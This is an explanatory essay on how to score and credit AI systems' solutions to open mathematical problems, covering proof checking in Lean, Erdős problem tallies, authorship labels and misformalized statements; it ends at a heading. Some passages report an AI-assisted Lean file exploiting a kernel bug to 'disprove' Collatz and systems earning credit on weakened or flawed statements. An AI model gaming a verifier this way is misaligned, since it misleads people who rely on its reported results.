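# How to score AI systems on open mathematical problems

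## Open problems, quantifiers and how a proof is checked

An open problem is a question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. Some are centuries old and have whole fields built around them, while others are passing remarks in old papers that hardly anyone has thought about since. At the end of 2025, AI systems began to answer such problems, first one at a time and then in bulk. Researchers who want to measure mathematical ability now use them as test questions, because a system cannot have memorized an answer that does not exist yet. But there is no answer key, so somebody has to decide whether each answer is right and how much it should count.

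A proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from axioms that mathematicians accept. A disproof of a statement is a proof of its negation. A conjecture is a statement that someone has proposed as likely to be true but has not proved. Many open problems are conjectures, though some are neutral questions, such as how large a set with a certain property can be. A problem is settled once someone has proved it, disproved it, or shown that neither is possible from the accepted axioms. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen between them showed that neither is possible for the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Evidence alone does not settle a problem, because a claim about all whole numbers may still fail after a computer has confirmed it in the first billion cases.

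### "For all" and "there exists"

The phrases "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), which logicians call quantifiers, give a mathematical statement most of its structure. A universal statement is a claim that every object of some kind has a property. An existence statement is a claim that at least one object does. An object that makes an existence statement true is called a witness, so 16 is a witness for "there exists an even square number".

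The most direct way to prove an existence statement is to produce a witness, but a proof can also show that a witness exists without identifying it. For example, there exist irrational numbers a and b for which a^b is rational. To prove this, let c be √2 raised to the power √2. If c is rational, then a = b = √2 works. If c is irrational, then a = c and b = √2 works, because c^√2 = (√2)^2 = 2. One of the two pairs must therefore be a witness, although the proof doesn't determine which.

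Negation swaps the quantifiers. To deny that every number on a list is even is to assert that some number on it is odd, and to deny that any number on it is even is to assert that all of them are odd. With two quantifiers in a row the "not" moves inward one step at a time and flips each quantifier as it passes. Start from the true statement that there is always a larger prime, and negate it:

- not (for all n, there exists a prime p with p > n)
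- there exists n such that not (there exists a prime p with p > n)
- there exists n such that, for all primes p, p ≤ n

The last line is the claim that there are only finitely many primes, which Euclid refuted. The order of the quantifiers also matters. Swapping them in the original statement gives "There exists a prime p such that, for all n, p > n", which is false because no prime is larger than itself.

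### Euler's conjecture on sums of powers

Fermat's Last Theorem is the universal statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy a^n + b^n = c^n when n is 3 or more. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler proposed an extension of it. He conjectured that, just as two cubes never add up to a cube, three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, four fifth powers never add up to a fifth, and so on for every higher exponent.

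The conjecture stood until 1966. Lander and Parkin (1966), in *Counterexample to Euler's Conjecture on sums of like powers*, a paper two sentences long, reported that a direct search on a CDC 6600, a supercomputer of the day, had turned up

27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ and 144⁵ both equal 61,917,364,224, which anyone can confirm with a calculator. A proof of Euler's sum of powers conjecture would have had to rule out infinitely many combinations of numbers and exponents, so it would have needed a general argument and a reader able to follow it. These five numbers disprove the universal statement that no four fifth powers add up to a fifth power, which is the same as proving the existence statement that some four do.

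Counterexamples can also be found by methods other than search. In 1986 Noam Elkies refuted the fourth-power case of Euler's conjecture with a method that turns points on a certain curve into solutions. It gives infinitely many, and the smallest he found was 2,682,440^4 + 15,365,639^4 + 18,796,760^4 = 20,615,673^4. On a list of refuted conjectures, this would look the same as the 1966 result, although Elkies also provided a theory. Nobody knows whether Euler was right for exponents of 6 and above.

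Whether an object is a witness also depends on the exact statement. *The fourth known primitive solution* (2026), a paper on the same fifth-power equation, reports a new solution with −1,340,632 among its terms, and a solution from 1996 also has a negative term. Both solve the equation in integers, but neither refutes Euler's conjecture, which concerned positive numbers. Moving the negative term across the equals sign makes it positive, but leaves three fifth powers on one side and two on the other.

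### Referees, verifiers and proof assistants

Traditionally, other mathematicians check a proof by reading it. A journal sends the paper to expert referees, some of whom go through it line by line, though many do not. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, points out that mathematicians know the published literature contains many mistakes. Publication is often only a first step, and according to Greiffenhagen, results gain acceptance when they hold up over time and other mathematicians use them.

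*AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by Tim Gehrunger on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts, gives the results of an AI review that looked for counterexamples to the claims in 656 preprints from before August 2026. A central claim needed reworking in about 6% of them, and another 30% had an error that was simple to fix. Two of 137 preprints from August and September (about 1.5%) had a major error. The count is small, so the drop may not mean much, but Gehrunger also reports that many colleagues now check their drafts with an AI model before posting them.

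The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton regard the social side of checking as the essence of proof. With Alan Perlis, they argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton use this argument to criticize AI-written mathematics, which in their view uses up the limited attention that this process depends on. Their paper is a polemic, and a proof can be correct before anyone has read it. Their point about attention is stronger, because referees cannot read hundreds of long proofs on demand, and a scoring scheme that relies on them will be slow and expensive.

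A program can fully check some results. A verifier is a program that checks whether a submitted object has the required properties, and for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture it needs about one line of code. The check is the same whether the numbers came from a search, a theory or a lucky guess. However, it can only confirm properties of the submitted object. Lander and Parkin also claimed that their example was the smallest, which checking the equation can't confirm. "No smaller fifth power is a sum of four fifth powers" is a universal statement, though over a finite range, and confirming it by brute force means trying some 18 million combinations, which a modern laptop can do easily.

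A proof assistant can check any kind of proof that someone has written in its language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This involves too many steps to do by hand, so software does it. The most popular such software among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. A person or an AI system writes a statement in Lean and then a proof, usually with the help of commands that search for steps and fill in routine ones. This produces a complete record of the argument, which a comparatively small program called the kernel accepts only if every step obeys the rules. The commands don't have to be reliable, because the kernel checks every step they produce.

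Proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library that by Hales's figures holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. A proof can cite anything in Mathlib in one line, but anything missing has to be built first, which can take far more work than the new mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős with a written proof of 18 pages, and the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) explains that this was mostly because Mathlib did not yet contain a deep result that the paper could simply cite. Until recently people did this work by hand. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. AI systems now do much of the work, and in 2026 Anthropic's systems produced a formal proof of Fermat's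 Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms that the proof uses. This guarantee means little if an author adds a false axiom or leaves a gap with the placeholder "sorry", which Lean accepts provisionally. To catch both, *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who believe they have proved something, tells readers to print the list of axioms behind the proof and check that it contains only Lean's three standard ones. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. For high-stakes cases, the developers recommend a tool named Comparator. Whoever sets the problem writes the statement in a separate trusted file, and Comparator checks that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement.

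The kernel is software and can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which claims that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The file exploited a missing check in the kernel that made it possible to prove a contradiction, from which anything follows. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) reports that the developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a report of the bug. The same file had also passed a slightly outdated version of a second, independently written checker because of an unrelated bug. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) announced that Lean comes with four additional kernels, one of which has a proof of its own consistency. A false proof would have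 to get past all of them, so kernel bugs are a small worry compared with the one that remains.

A kernel cannot check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 with n = 3 is a counterexample, and a system that submitted it would have a valid disproof of something labeled "FermatsLastTheorem". An expert spots this error at once because the code is only two lines long. But a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a central problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and only a person who reads the definitions can judge whether it states the conjecture correctly.

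The formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. In OpenAI's large October 2026 release of AI-written papers, about 290 came with Lean code. By Xena's count, the code for about 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One of the 38 has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers a corollary. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that even when the Lean code states the right theorem, an AI translator may change the argument when putting it into Lean, so a successful check does not show that the written proof is correct. That matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof. It matters much less for deciding whether the problem is settled, since a correct formal statement with an accepted proof is enough.

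### Why scoring became a practical question in 2026

For most of history nobody needed a scoring rule for open problems, because solutions arrived slowly enough for specialists to form an opinion of each. As an example of the older pace, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 of the Erdős problems cataloged on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's website changed from open to solved over the 20 months to August 2025, some only because a forgotten proof had come to light. In May 2026 a single Google DeepMind system settled 9 of the 353 it attempted, for a few hundred dollars apiece. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers, which took an average of about three hours of model work each, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). DeMillo and Lipton put the number of open problems involved at 372.

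But 372 is a count of "full or partial" solutions, and other tallies combine new solutions with old ones. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that, of 13 Erdős problems, it had solved four and found existing solutions to the other nine in the literature. A few weeks earlier two enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, had announced an AI solution to Problem 333. Within hours another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

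Even new and complete solutions differ enormously in the importance and difficulty of the problems they solve. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and took only modest effort to solve, while others are central to entire subfields. Bloom picked out 68 unsolved Erdős problems that he considered both significant and difficult, and estimated that AI had so far solved only three to five of that caliber. Barreto and Price achieved a genuine first in January with Problem 728, a question about when certain numbers are divisible by others. A count of solved problems gives that result the same weight as OpenAI's model refuting a conjecture in May, in a paper that the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers would have recommended to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation".

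## When an open problem counts as solved by an AI system

To say that an AI system solved an open problem is to make several claims at once: someone has settled the problem, nobody had settled it before, and the AI system did the work that mattered. People who repeat the news usually also mean that the result was worth having. (The answer must fit the question its proposer had in mind too, and even a correct proof can fail to do that.)

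Some of these claims are easier to check than others. A correct proof of the full statement settles a problem for good. A literature search can turn up an old paper showing that the problem was already solved, but finding no such paper doesn't prove that the problem was open. Assessing the AI system's share of the work and the value of the result takes judgment, although good records make the share much easier to assess.

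### Full, partial and conditional answers

Google DeepMind's May 2026 figure of 9 solved Erdős problems out of 353 counts formal statements, and some problems had several, one for each part or variant. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, explain that the nine successes covered seven problems, of which the system unambiguously settled four. One of the four is Problem 26, where the system refuted a weaker claim than the original and therefore refuted the original too. For Problem 741, the answer depends on what "density" means, though Bloom's website now marks it as solved. The system also settled two of the three parts of Problem 12 and a variant of Problem 138, but both problems remain open. One could fairly describe the same run as settling nine statements, four problems, or five problems if Problem 741 is included.

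Giving credit for each part of a problem encourages people to split problems, because the same theorem earns more when the problem is divided into smaller parts. Under all-or-nothing credit, solving two thirds of Problem 12 earns the same score as making no progress. Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark from 68 Erdős conjectures that Bloom selected. Where a problem contained several candidate questions, Bloom chose the one that best captured its spirit, which was usually the hardest. This method still gives no credit for partial progress, but it stops anyone from picking the easy part afterwards.

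Whether a result is partial also depends on which statement one compares it with. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the hypothesis places them on its center line. One of the papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 proves that there are none in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. Mathematicians could previously exclude only a narrowing sliver, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem "a very strong intermediate result" that nobody had expected anyone to prove without proving the full hypothesis. The theorem partially answers the Riemann hypothesis, but it completely answers the question of whether any such zero-free strip exists. Since every theorem completely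 answers some question, the label "full solution" is most informative when the question was on a list beforehand.

Announcements tend to blur the difference between solving a problem and making progress on it. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) introduces ten results, each of which "resolves or makes substantial progress on" an open problem. For the October release, Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems (about 234) and solutions to special cases for another 27%.

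When a problem asks for an improvement on the best known bound, someone has to decide how much improvement is enough. Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of about 50 unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check, includes problems of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, such a problem counts as solved once anyone breaks the initial record, because the benchmark includes only records that people have worked hard to beat. Breaking the record again would be harder to interpret, because the new record will not have had the same attention. A problem that asks for an object can also be resolved by a proof that no such object exists. Epoch AI's programs cannot check such a proof, so Epoch AI waits for mathematicians to accept it, and then credits AI if the proof is primarily the work of AI.

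Mathematicians also value results that leave a conjecture undecided. Suppose someone shows that a conjecture C implies the Collatz conjecture. Nobody can then prove C without also proving Collatz, and Adamczewski and Bloom write that mathematicians would often consider such a result the definitive word on C. Their benchmark gives credit only for proving C or its negation, so it gives none for this implication or for a proof that C is independent of the axioms. Epoch AI's other benchmark can't credit the implication either, because there is no object to check.

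A proof that a famous hypothesis implies a conjecture C is a conditional proof of C, and it becomes a full proof as soon as the hypothesis is proved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) dates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to November 20, 2026. On that day, every theorem that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis became unconditional, without further work on those theorems. Knowing that a proof of C would also prove the Riemann hypothesis used to be a good reason not to attempt C, and that reason is now weaker.

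A solved problem can also reopen. Within four days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn 3 proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. Another paper in the release proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages and relies on two other papers from the same release, so an error in any of the three could reopen the question. A complete Lean proof removes most of this risk, and 42% of the results came with one. A count of solved problems that includes results without one should state the date of the count.

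### Why an "open" label is provisional

In October 2025 OpenAI employees announced solutions to problems that other people had already solved. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had turned up answers to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Weil had treated problems listed as open as if no one had solved them.

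Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that GPT-5 had found published solutions Bloom had not known about. Bloom explained that the open label on the site "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, commented, "This is embarrassing." Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread it apologized. Bloom still found the literature search useful and impressive, and it made the list more accurate.

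Calling a problem open means claiming that no paper anywhere solves it. A literature search can't prove this, because it may have missed a forgotten paper. After Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used AI to solve Problem 333, it turned out that the problem had been solved 48 years earlier. In a post on Bloom's site, which Quanta Magazine later quoted, Barreto asked other users to search harder for existing solutions to problems marked as open, and admitted that he had "fallen for this twice".

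In the GPT-5 episode, the model retrieved other people's proofs, whereas Barreto and Price's model wrote a proof of a result that someone had already proved. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, keeps a public wiki of AI contributions to the Erdős problems, with a separate section for AI solutions that were later found to have an earlier human solution. Any AI solution that looks new today could still be moved to that section. Solutions listed there do not count as solving open problems, because humans had already solved those problems. They may still be evidence of ability, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the earlier proof was in the model's training data, which outsiders can rarely find out.

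Openness also comes in degrees. In January 2026 Tao observed that for many of the short problems AI systems had solved on their own, people later found a very similar result in the literature, proved by a similar method. The exact problems were open, but most of the work needed to solve them had already been done. When Epoch AI launched the pilot of its benchmark, it warned in *FrontierMath* that a solution resting on an overlooked result of this kind would be much weaker evidence of advancing capabilities. It did not discount solutions that adapt known results in new ways, since much mathematical research does the same.

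A well-known problem is less likely to have an overlooked solution, because more people would have noticed one. The "open" label is therefore more reliable for the most important problems than for obscure ones, which supplied many of the early AI successes.

A problem also stops being open as soon as one system solves it, which complicates comparisons between systems. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Barreto and Price were the first to get a solution to one of the benchmark's problems, using GPT-5.4 Pro. Another user, Geby Jaff, got a solution shortly afterwards, and in Epoch AI's own tests Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all solved the problem at least some of the time. Only the first solution was a discovery, but the others are nearly as good as evidence of ability, provided that the models had no access to the published answer.

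Epoch AI retires a problem once it is solved, so its benchmark does not give each model a percentage score. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest dropping any of their 68 conjectures that were resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. A model that solves a conjecture after someone else has published a solution gets no credit for the discovery, but the conjecture is still a fair test of its ability if the model could not have seen that solution.

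### Who contributed the core ideas

Tao's January post arranges AI involvement in the Erdős problems along a spectrum. At one end, AI systems worked alone on problems with short solutions that use standard techniques. In other cases, they improved an existing proof, such as by extending a partial solution to a full one, or supplied crucial calculations and key steps while working with people. At the other end, people wrote difficult papers mostly by traditional means and used AI for code, references or pictures. Tao observed at the time that the more the AI did, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. OpenAI's result in May did not fit that pattern. It refuted an Erdős conjecture that limits how many pairs of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites it as a significant autonomous contribution.

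Epoch AI has had to divide this spectrum into labeled categories. In August 2026, it marked a problem as "solved by AI" only if AI had unambiguously contributed the core ideas, and it relied heavily on what the authors said about AI's contribution. Two solutions that month were hard to classify under this rule.

#### The Mathieu group M23

The Galois group of a polynomial describes the symmetries among its roots. The inverse Galois problem asks whether every finite group arises in this way from a polynomial with rational coefficients. The finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and 26 of them, called "sporadic", belong to no infinite family. In the 1980s, mathematicians showed that 25 of the sporadic groups arise this way, though one case contained an error that they later corrected. The exception was M23, a group with 10,200,960 elements. On *Inverse Galois*, the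 benchmark's page for the problem, Epoch AI rated a solution as a major advance, counted 5 to 10 mathematicians who had made a serious attempt, and guessed that an expert would need 3 to 12 months.

Huang, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *The Mathieu group M23 is a Galois group over Q*, gave an explicit polynomial of degree 23. The standard method starts from three classes of elements in the group and works directly when exactly one geometric object, called a cover, corresponds to them. For M23, no suitable choice of classes gives exactly one cover. The team took the choice with the fewest covers, seven, and computed the corresponding curves numerically. The symmetries of the algebraic numbers left one of the seven fixed, which was what the team needed, though one might have expected them to mix all seven. The team calls this miraculous and offers no conceptual explanation. They then checked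 the final polynomials exactly, without AI.

The project began at a workshop on AI and number theory in late May, and the paper is dated August 8. The six authors wrote all the text themselves. They used two Claude models and one from OpenAI to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches, devise computational strategies and check results. Ruling out approaches and devising strategies look like core mathematical work, especially in this proof, where the decisive step was a computation that theory gave little reason to expect would succeed. But this list of tasks does not show how much of that work the models did.

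On August 11 Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans. It quoted one author as saying that "the boundaries between the human- and AI-contributed reasoning are not clear", and another as crediting several key decisions to the mathematical judgment of the people on the team. The classification was right under a rule that required an unambiguous AI contribution, but it does not mean that the humans would have succeeded without AI.

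#### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians conjecture that one exists for every size divisible by four, and 668 was the smallest of these sizes for which nobody had found one. In August 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted one of size 668 on X, along with matrices for all the other missing sizes up to 2,000. The post attributed them to "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude.

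In *New Hadamard matrices*, Nechita (2026) describes checking the matrix on a phone with about 20 lines of code written by an AI system. But the post did not explain how the team had found the matrix. Nechita guessed that the team had combined new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that kept the model working toward an exact solution. Epoch AI had anticipated a similar case in its pilot announcement. It wrote that if an AI system proposes a search and a company runs it on a supercomputer for a month, the solution may involve less mathematical insight than expected.

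On August 12, a day after its decision on M23, Epoch AI marked the Hadamard matrix problem as solved by AI. It called the decision provisional and promised to revise it if further reports showed that humans had contributed significantly to the core ideas. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. The M23 authors published their method and were candid about the blurred line between human and AI work, so AI got no credit. The Hadamard team had published a matrix and a credit line, which is weak evidence that the core ideas came unambiguously from AI. A rule that depends on authors' accounts can favor those who disclose least. Authors also have interests of their own; Alpöge, for example, works for the company that makes Claude.

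#### The "human + AI" label

On September 16, Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems in which AI was instrumental but did not work autonomously. By then it had seen several cases in which people actively directed an AI system and would probably not have succeeded without it. In its changelog, Epoch AI describes the old rule as requiring complete autonomy, which is stricter than the August test of who supplied the core ideas. Epoch AI relabeled several problems that day without naming them, and as of late November the changelog contained no later decision naming M23 or the Hadamard matrix.

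M23 would fit the new label if AI was instrumental, as the authors' list of uses suggests. This would affect any tally with only two categories, because Epoch AI recommends counting "human + AI" as AI in those cases. The same polynomial, found in the same way, would then move from the human column to the AI column. A report can avoid this problem by giving all three counts. The new label is still an improvement because it keeps the mixed cases visible.

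Human effort can also be large without being mathematical. Price told Quanta Magazine that he does not understand enough mathematics to verify the solutions he obtains. He asks a chatbot for a solution, gives the answer to a fresh copy to check, and repeats this until he has something that seems to work. A strict autonomy rule might exclude such results, but the AI would get credit under a rule based on who supplied the ideas. Author lists do not reliably show who supplied them. Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, says that his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI" because the ideas were not his. The paper that refuted the unit distance conjecture, by contrast, lists only OpenAI as its author.

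People outside a project may deserve credit too. In September, Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* described a dispute over OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about equations for fluid flow, and its possible connection to the work of two human researchers.

The best remedy is to fix the conditions before the work starts. Adamczewski and Bloom run every model in the same published software, with the same budget and no human guidance, so nobody has to work out afterwards who contributed which ideas. Company announcements seldom meet this standard. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of its October proofs, and it said that the result on the zeros of the zeta function did not come from its standard procedure. The label is unclear even for the Riemann hypothesis, because djbinder credits the proof to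 Alpöge working with internal Claude models, which fits "human + AI" at least as well as "solved by AI".

### Whether the result is worth crediting

A new, complete and autonomous solution may still be of little interest. Epoch AI therefore assigns each problem in its benchmark to one of four notability tiers before anyone solves it. The examples below come from the pilot version.

| Tier | What Epoch AI requires | Example |
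|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | The problem is at least 10 years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has connections to broader questions | A graph that proves a particular lower bound in Ramsey theory |
| Solid result | A strong researcher in the area would be happy to solve problems like this in a typical paper, though few people outside the subfield would engage with it | A family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
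| Major advance | The median researcher in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution | A polynomial with Galois group M23 |
| Breakthrough | The median mathematician in any area would want to know, and the result could be among the year's best | An algorithm that decides whether changing one crossing can untie a knot |

Anyone can look up a problem's age and how many teams have tried it. The higher tiers depend on how mathematicians would react to a solution that does not exist yet, and they disagree about that. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, the mathematician Daniel Litt writes that he "frankly" does "not care for" some of the problems, though he defers to specialists. In the same commentary, Bloom expects every reader to wonder why some of the problems were included. He says the same of the 68 Erdős problems, a selection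 that he and Adamczewski call "very personal and subjective".

This is a good reason to distrust fine distinctions between problems, but giving every problem equal weight is also a judgment, and a worse one, since hardly any mathematician would value a forgotten remark by Erdős as highly as the Riemann hypothesis. One alternative is to rank problems by the prizes Erdős offered, which were larger for problems he thought harder or more important. Another is to use a list of 500 problems that AI systems ranked as the most important in mathematics. Leech and colleagues note that the October release contains claimed proofs for 90 of them. These rankings rely on one man or a set of models instead of an editorial board.

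Tiers are most useful when people assign them in advance and don't change them afterward. Epoch AI called its pilot a preregistration of how interesting the problems were, partly to guard against accusations that it had changed its standards later. It has not fully kept to those ratings. GPT-5.4 Pro achieved the benchmark's first AI success by solving a problem in the "moderately interesting" tier. On July 31, Epoch AI removed that problem because, in hindsight, it fell below the minimum bar for notability. In March, it had removed another problem, which also has an AI-generated solution, because no solution would be publishable in its own right.

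Both removals may have been correct. But a problem often looks easier and less interesting once someone has solved it, and if only solved problems are reviewed again, AI systems will lose credit for their successes while unsolved problems keep their ratings. It would be fairer to review solved and unsolved problems together, or to publish the revised rating beside the original.

Even a perfect rating of the problem would not measure the ideas in the solution. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a small change in existing methods, missed by everyone, can solve a famously difficult problem. The October theorem on the zeta function shows how much the importance of a problem and the originality of its solution can differ. Leech and colleagues call the theorem's significance unprecedented, but on its originality they quote a verdict of "nothing much" and add their own question mark. The paper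 proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, but presents its main contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

Bloom would therefore have people read the solutions and ask whether the methods are new, whether they solve other problems, and whether they change how mathematicians understand an area. Answering these questions may take years or decades, so a score published soon after a solution has to be based mainly on what mathematicians thought of the problem before it was solved.

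## The question as written and the question as meant

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team ran an AI system on the 700 Erdős problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open at the time. The system produced 63 correct solutions, but 50 of them solved problems that Erdős had not meant to pose.

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) explains how the team arrived at these figures. The system, Aletheia, reviewed its own answers and passed 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians judged 12 of those ambiguous, some because the question was open-ended, and graded the other 200.

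| Grade | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Most of the mismatches came from ambiguous terms. Nobody had given Aletheia the definitions that Bloom's site uses, so it often used a meaning that is valid elsewhere but was not the intended one, and many of the resulting problems were trivial. Other statements contained mistakes because someone had miscopied the problem or Erdős had left something out. The site copied Problem 75 accurately from a paper by Erdős, and Aletheia correctly solved the nontrivial problem stated there. Outside experts then told the team that Erdős had misstated the problem in that paper.

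The team spent more time working out what the problems meant, and whether anyone had already solved them, than checking the proofs. A proof assistant would not have helped with interpreting the problems or finding earlier solutions.

Systems are more likely to solve a problem when a flaw in its statement makes it easy, so these figures do not mean that most of Bloom's problems have flawed statements. Suppose that 35 of the 700 statements (5%) were easy by accident, and that a system solved all of those and 13 of the 665 sound ones. Flawed statements would then account for 73% of its correct solutions. For a stronger system that solved the same 35 and 200 of the sound problems, that share would be 15%. Flawed statements therefore distort results most when systems can solve only a few of the sound problems, as in 2025.

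### How formal statements go wrong

Writing a problem in Lean removes the ambiguity, but the person who writes it can choose the wrong meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 Lean statements, 1,642 of them open problems, which Google DeepMind researchers maintain with outside contributors. They call a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended one a misformalization, and sort misformalizations by where the error arose:

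- **Translation:** the informal statement is accurate and explicit, but the Lean version does not match it. An example is the version of Fermat's Last Theorem that forgets to exclude zero.
- **Underspecified:** the informal statement is accurate but lacks detail. Mathematicians often leave out trivial exceptions because they expect readers to exclude them.
- **Source:** the informal statement is not what its author intended, so even a perfect translation is wrong. Problem 75 belongs here.

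Contributors have fixed 291 misformalizations. The two most common types, "misrepresentation" (48%) and "semantic" errors (35%), are both translation errors, so at least 83% of the known errors arose when someone wrote the Lean code. Errors in the source text probably make up a larger share of the misformalizations that nobody has found yet, because a Lean expert can find a translation error by comparing the code with the text, but finding a source error takes someone who knows the subject. The Aletheia study gave the system problems in ordinary language, so none of its 50 mismatches could have come from translation into Lean.

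The maintainers also audited a fixed set of 100 statements, most of them already solved or simple tests, and found at least 14 that were unfaithful. Seven of these were still valid problems and at least as hard as the originals, four were impossible to prove as written, and three were weaker than intended. A system can get undeserved credit for proving a weakened statement. It can't get credit for proving an unprovable one, but if a mistake made the statement false, a benchmark that also accepts disproofs will credit the system for finding the mistake.

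To find such errors, the maintainers regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, looking for both proofs and disproofs. When they inspect the results by hand, they mostly find misformalizations. This is a good reason to reread the statement whenever a system quickly solves a supposedly hard problem.

### Erdős problems 124, 978 and 741

#### Problem 124: two versions of one question

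Problem 124 concerns several different whole numbers d, each at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d − 1) add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The problem is to determine whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of these numbers, with each power of each number used at most once.

In late 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the Lean statement to Harmonic's AI system Aristotle, which proved it. The question as stated has a short solution. List all the powers in increasing order, starting with a 1 for each base, and let x be any later power on the list. For each base d, let d^m be the first power of d that is not listed before x. The smaller powers of d add up to (d^m − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1) because d^m is at least x. Over all the bases, these sums come to at least x − 1. So if the powers before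 x can make every number up to their total, adding x extends the range without leaving a gap. Every positive whole number is therefore such a sum.

There are two accounts of what was wrong with the statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean version initially contained an unintended extra hypothesis, which Aristotle's proof did not use. Terence Tao wrote soon after the result that Erdős had posed the problem in three papers but omitted a key hypothesis in two of them, which turned the problem into a consequence of a known theorem. Both accounts can be right, since one concerns the Lean code and the other concerns Erdős's papers.

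The harder version comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li. It allows only the kth and higher powers of each base, for any k chosen in advance, and the bases must have no common factor (otherwise every sum would be a multiple of it). Without the small powers, the sum of the earlier terms can fall short of x by a fixed amount, so the short argument fails. Correcting the Lean code would not have revealed this, because the corrected code still encoded the easier version.

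#### Problem 978: missing conditions

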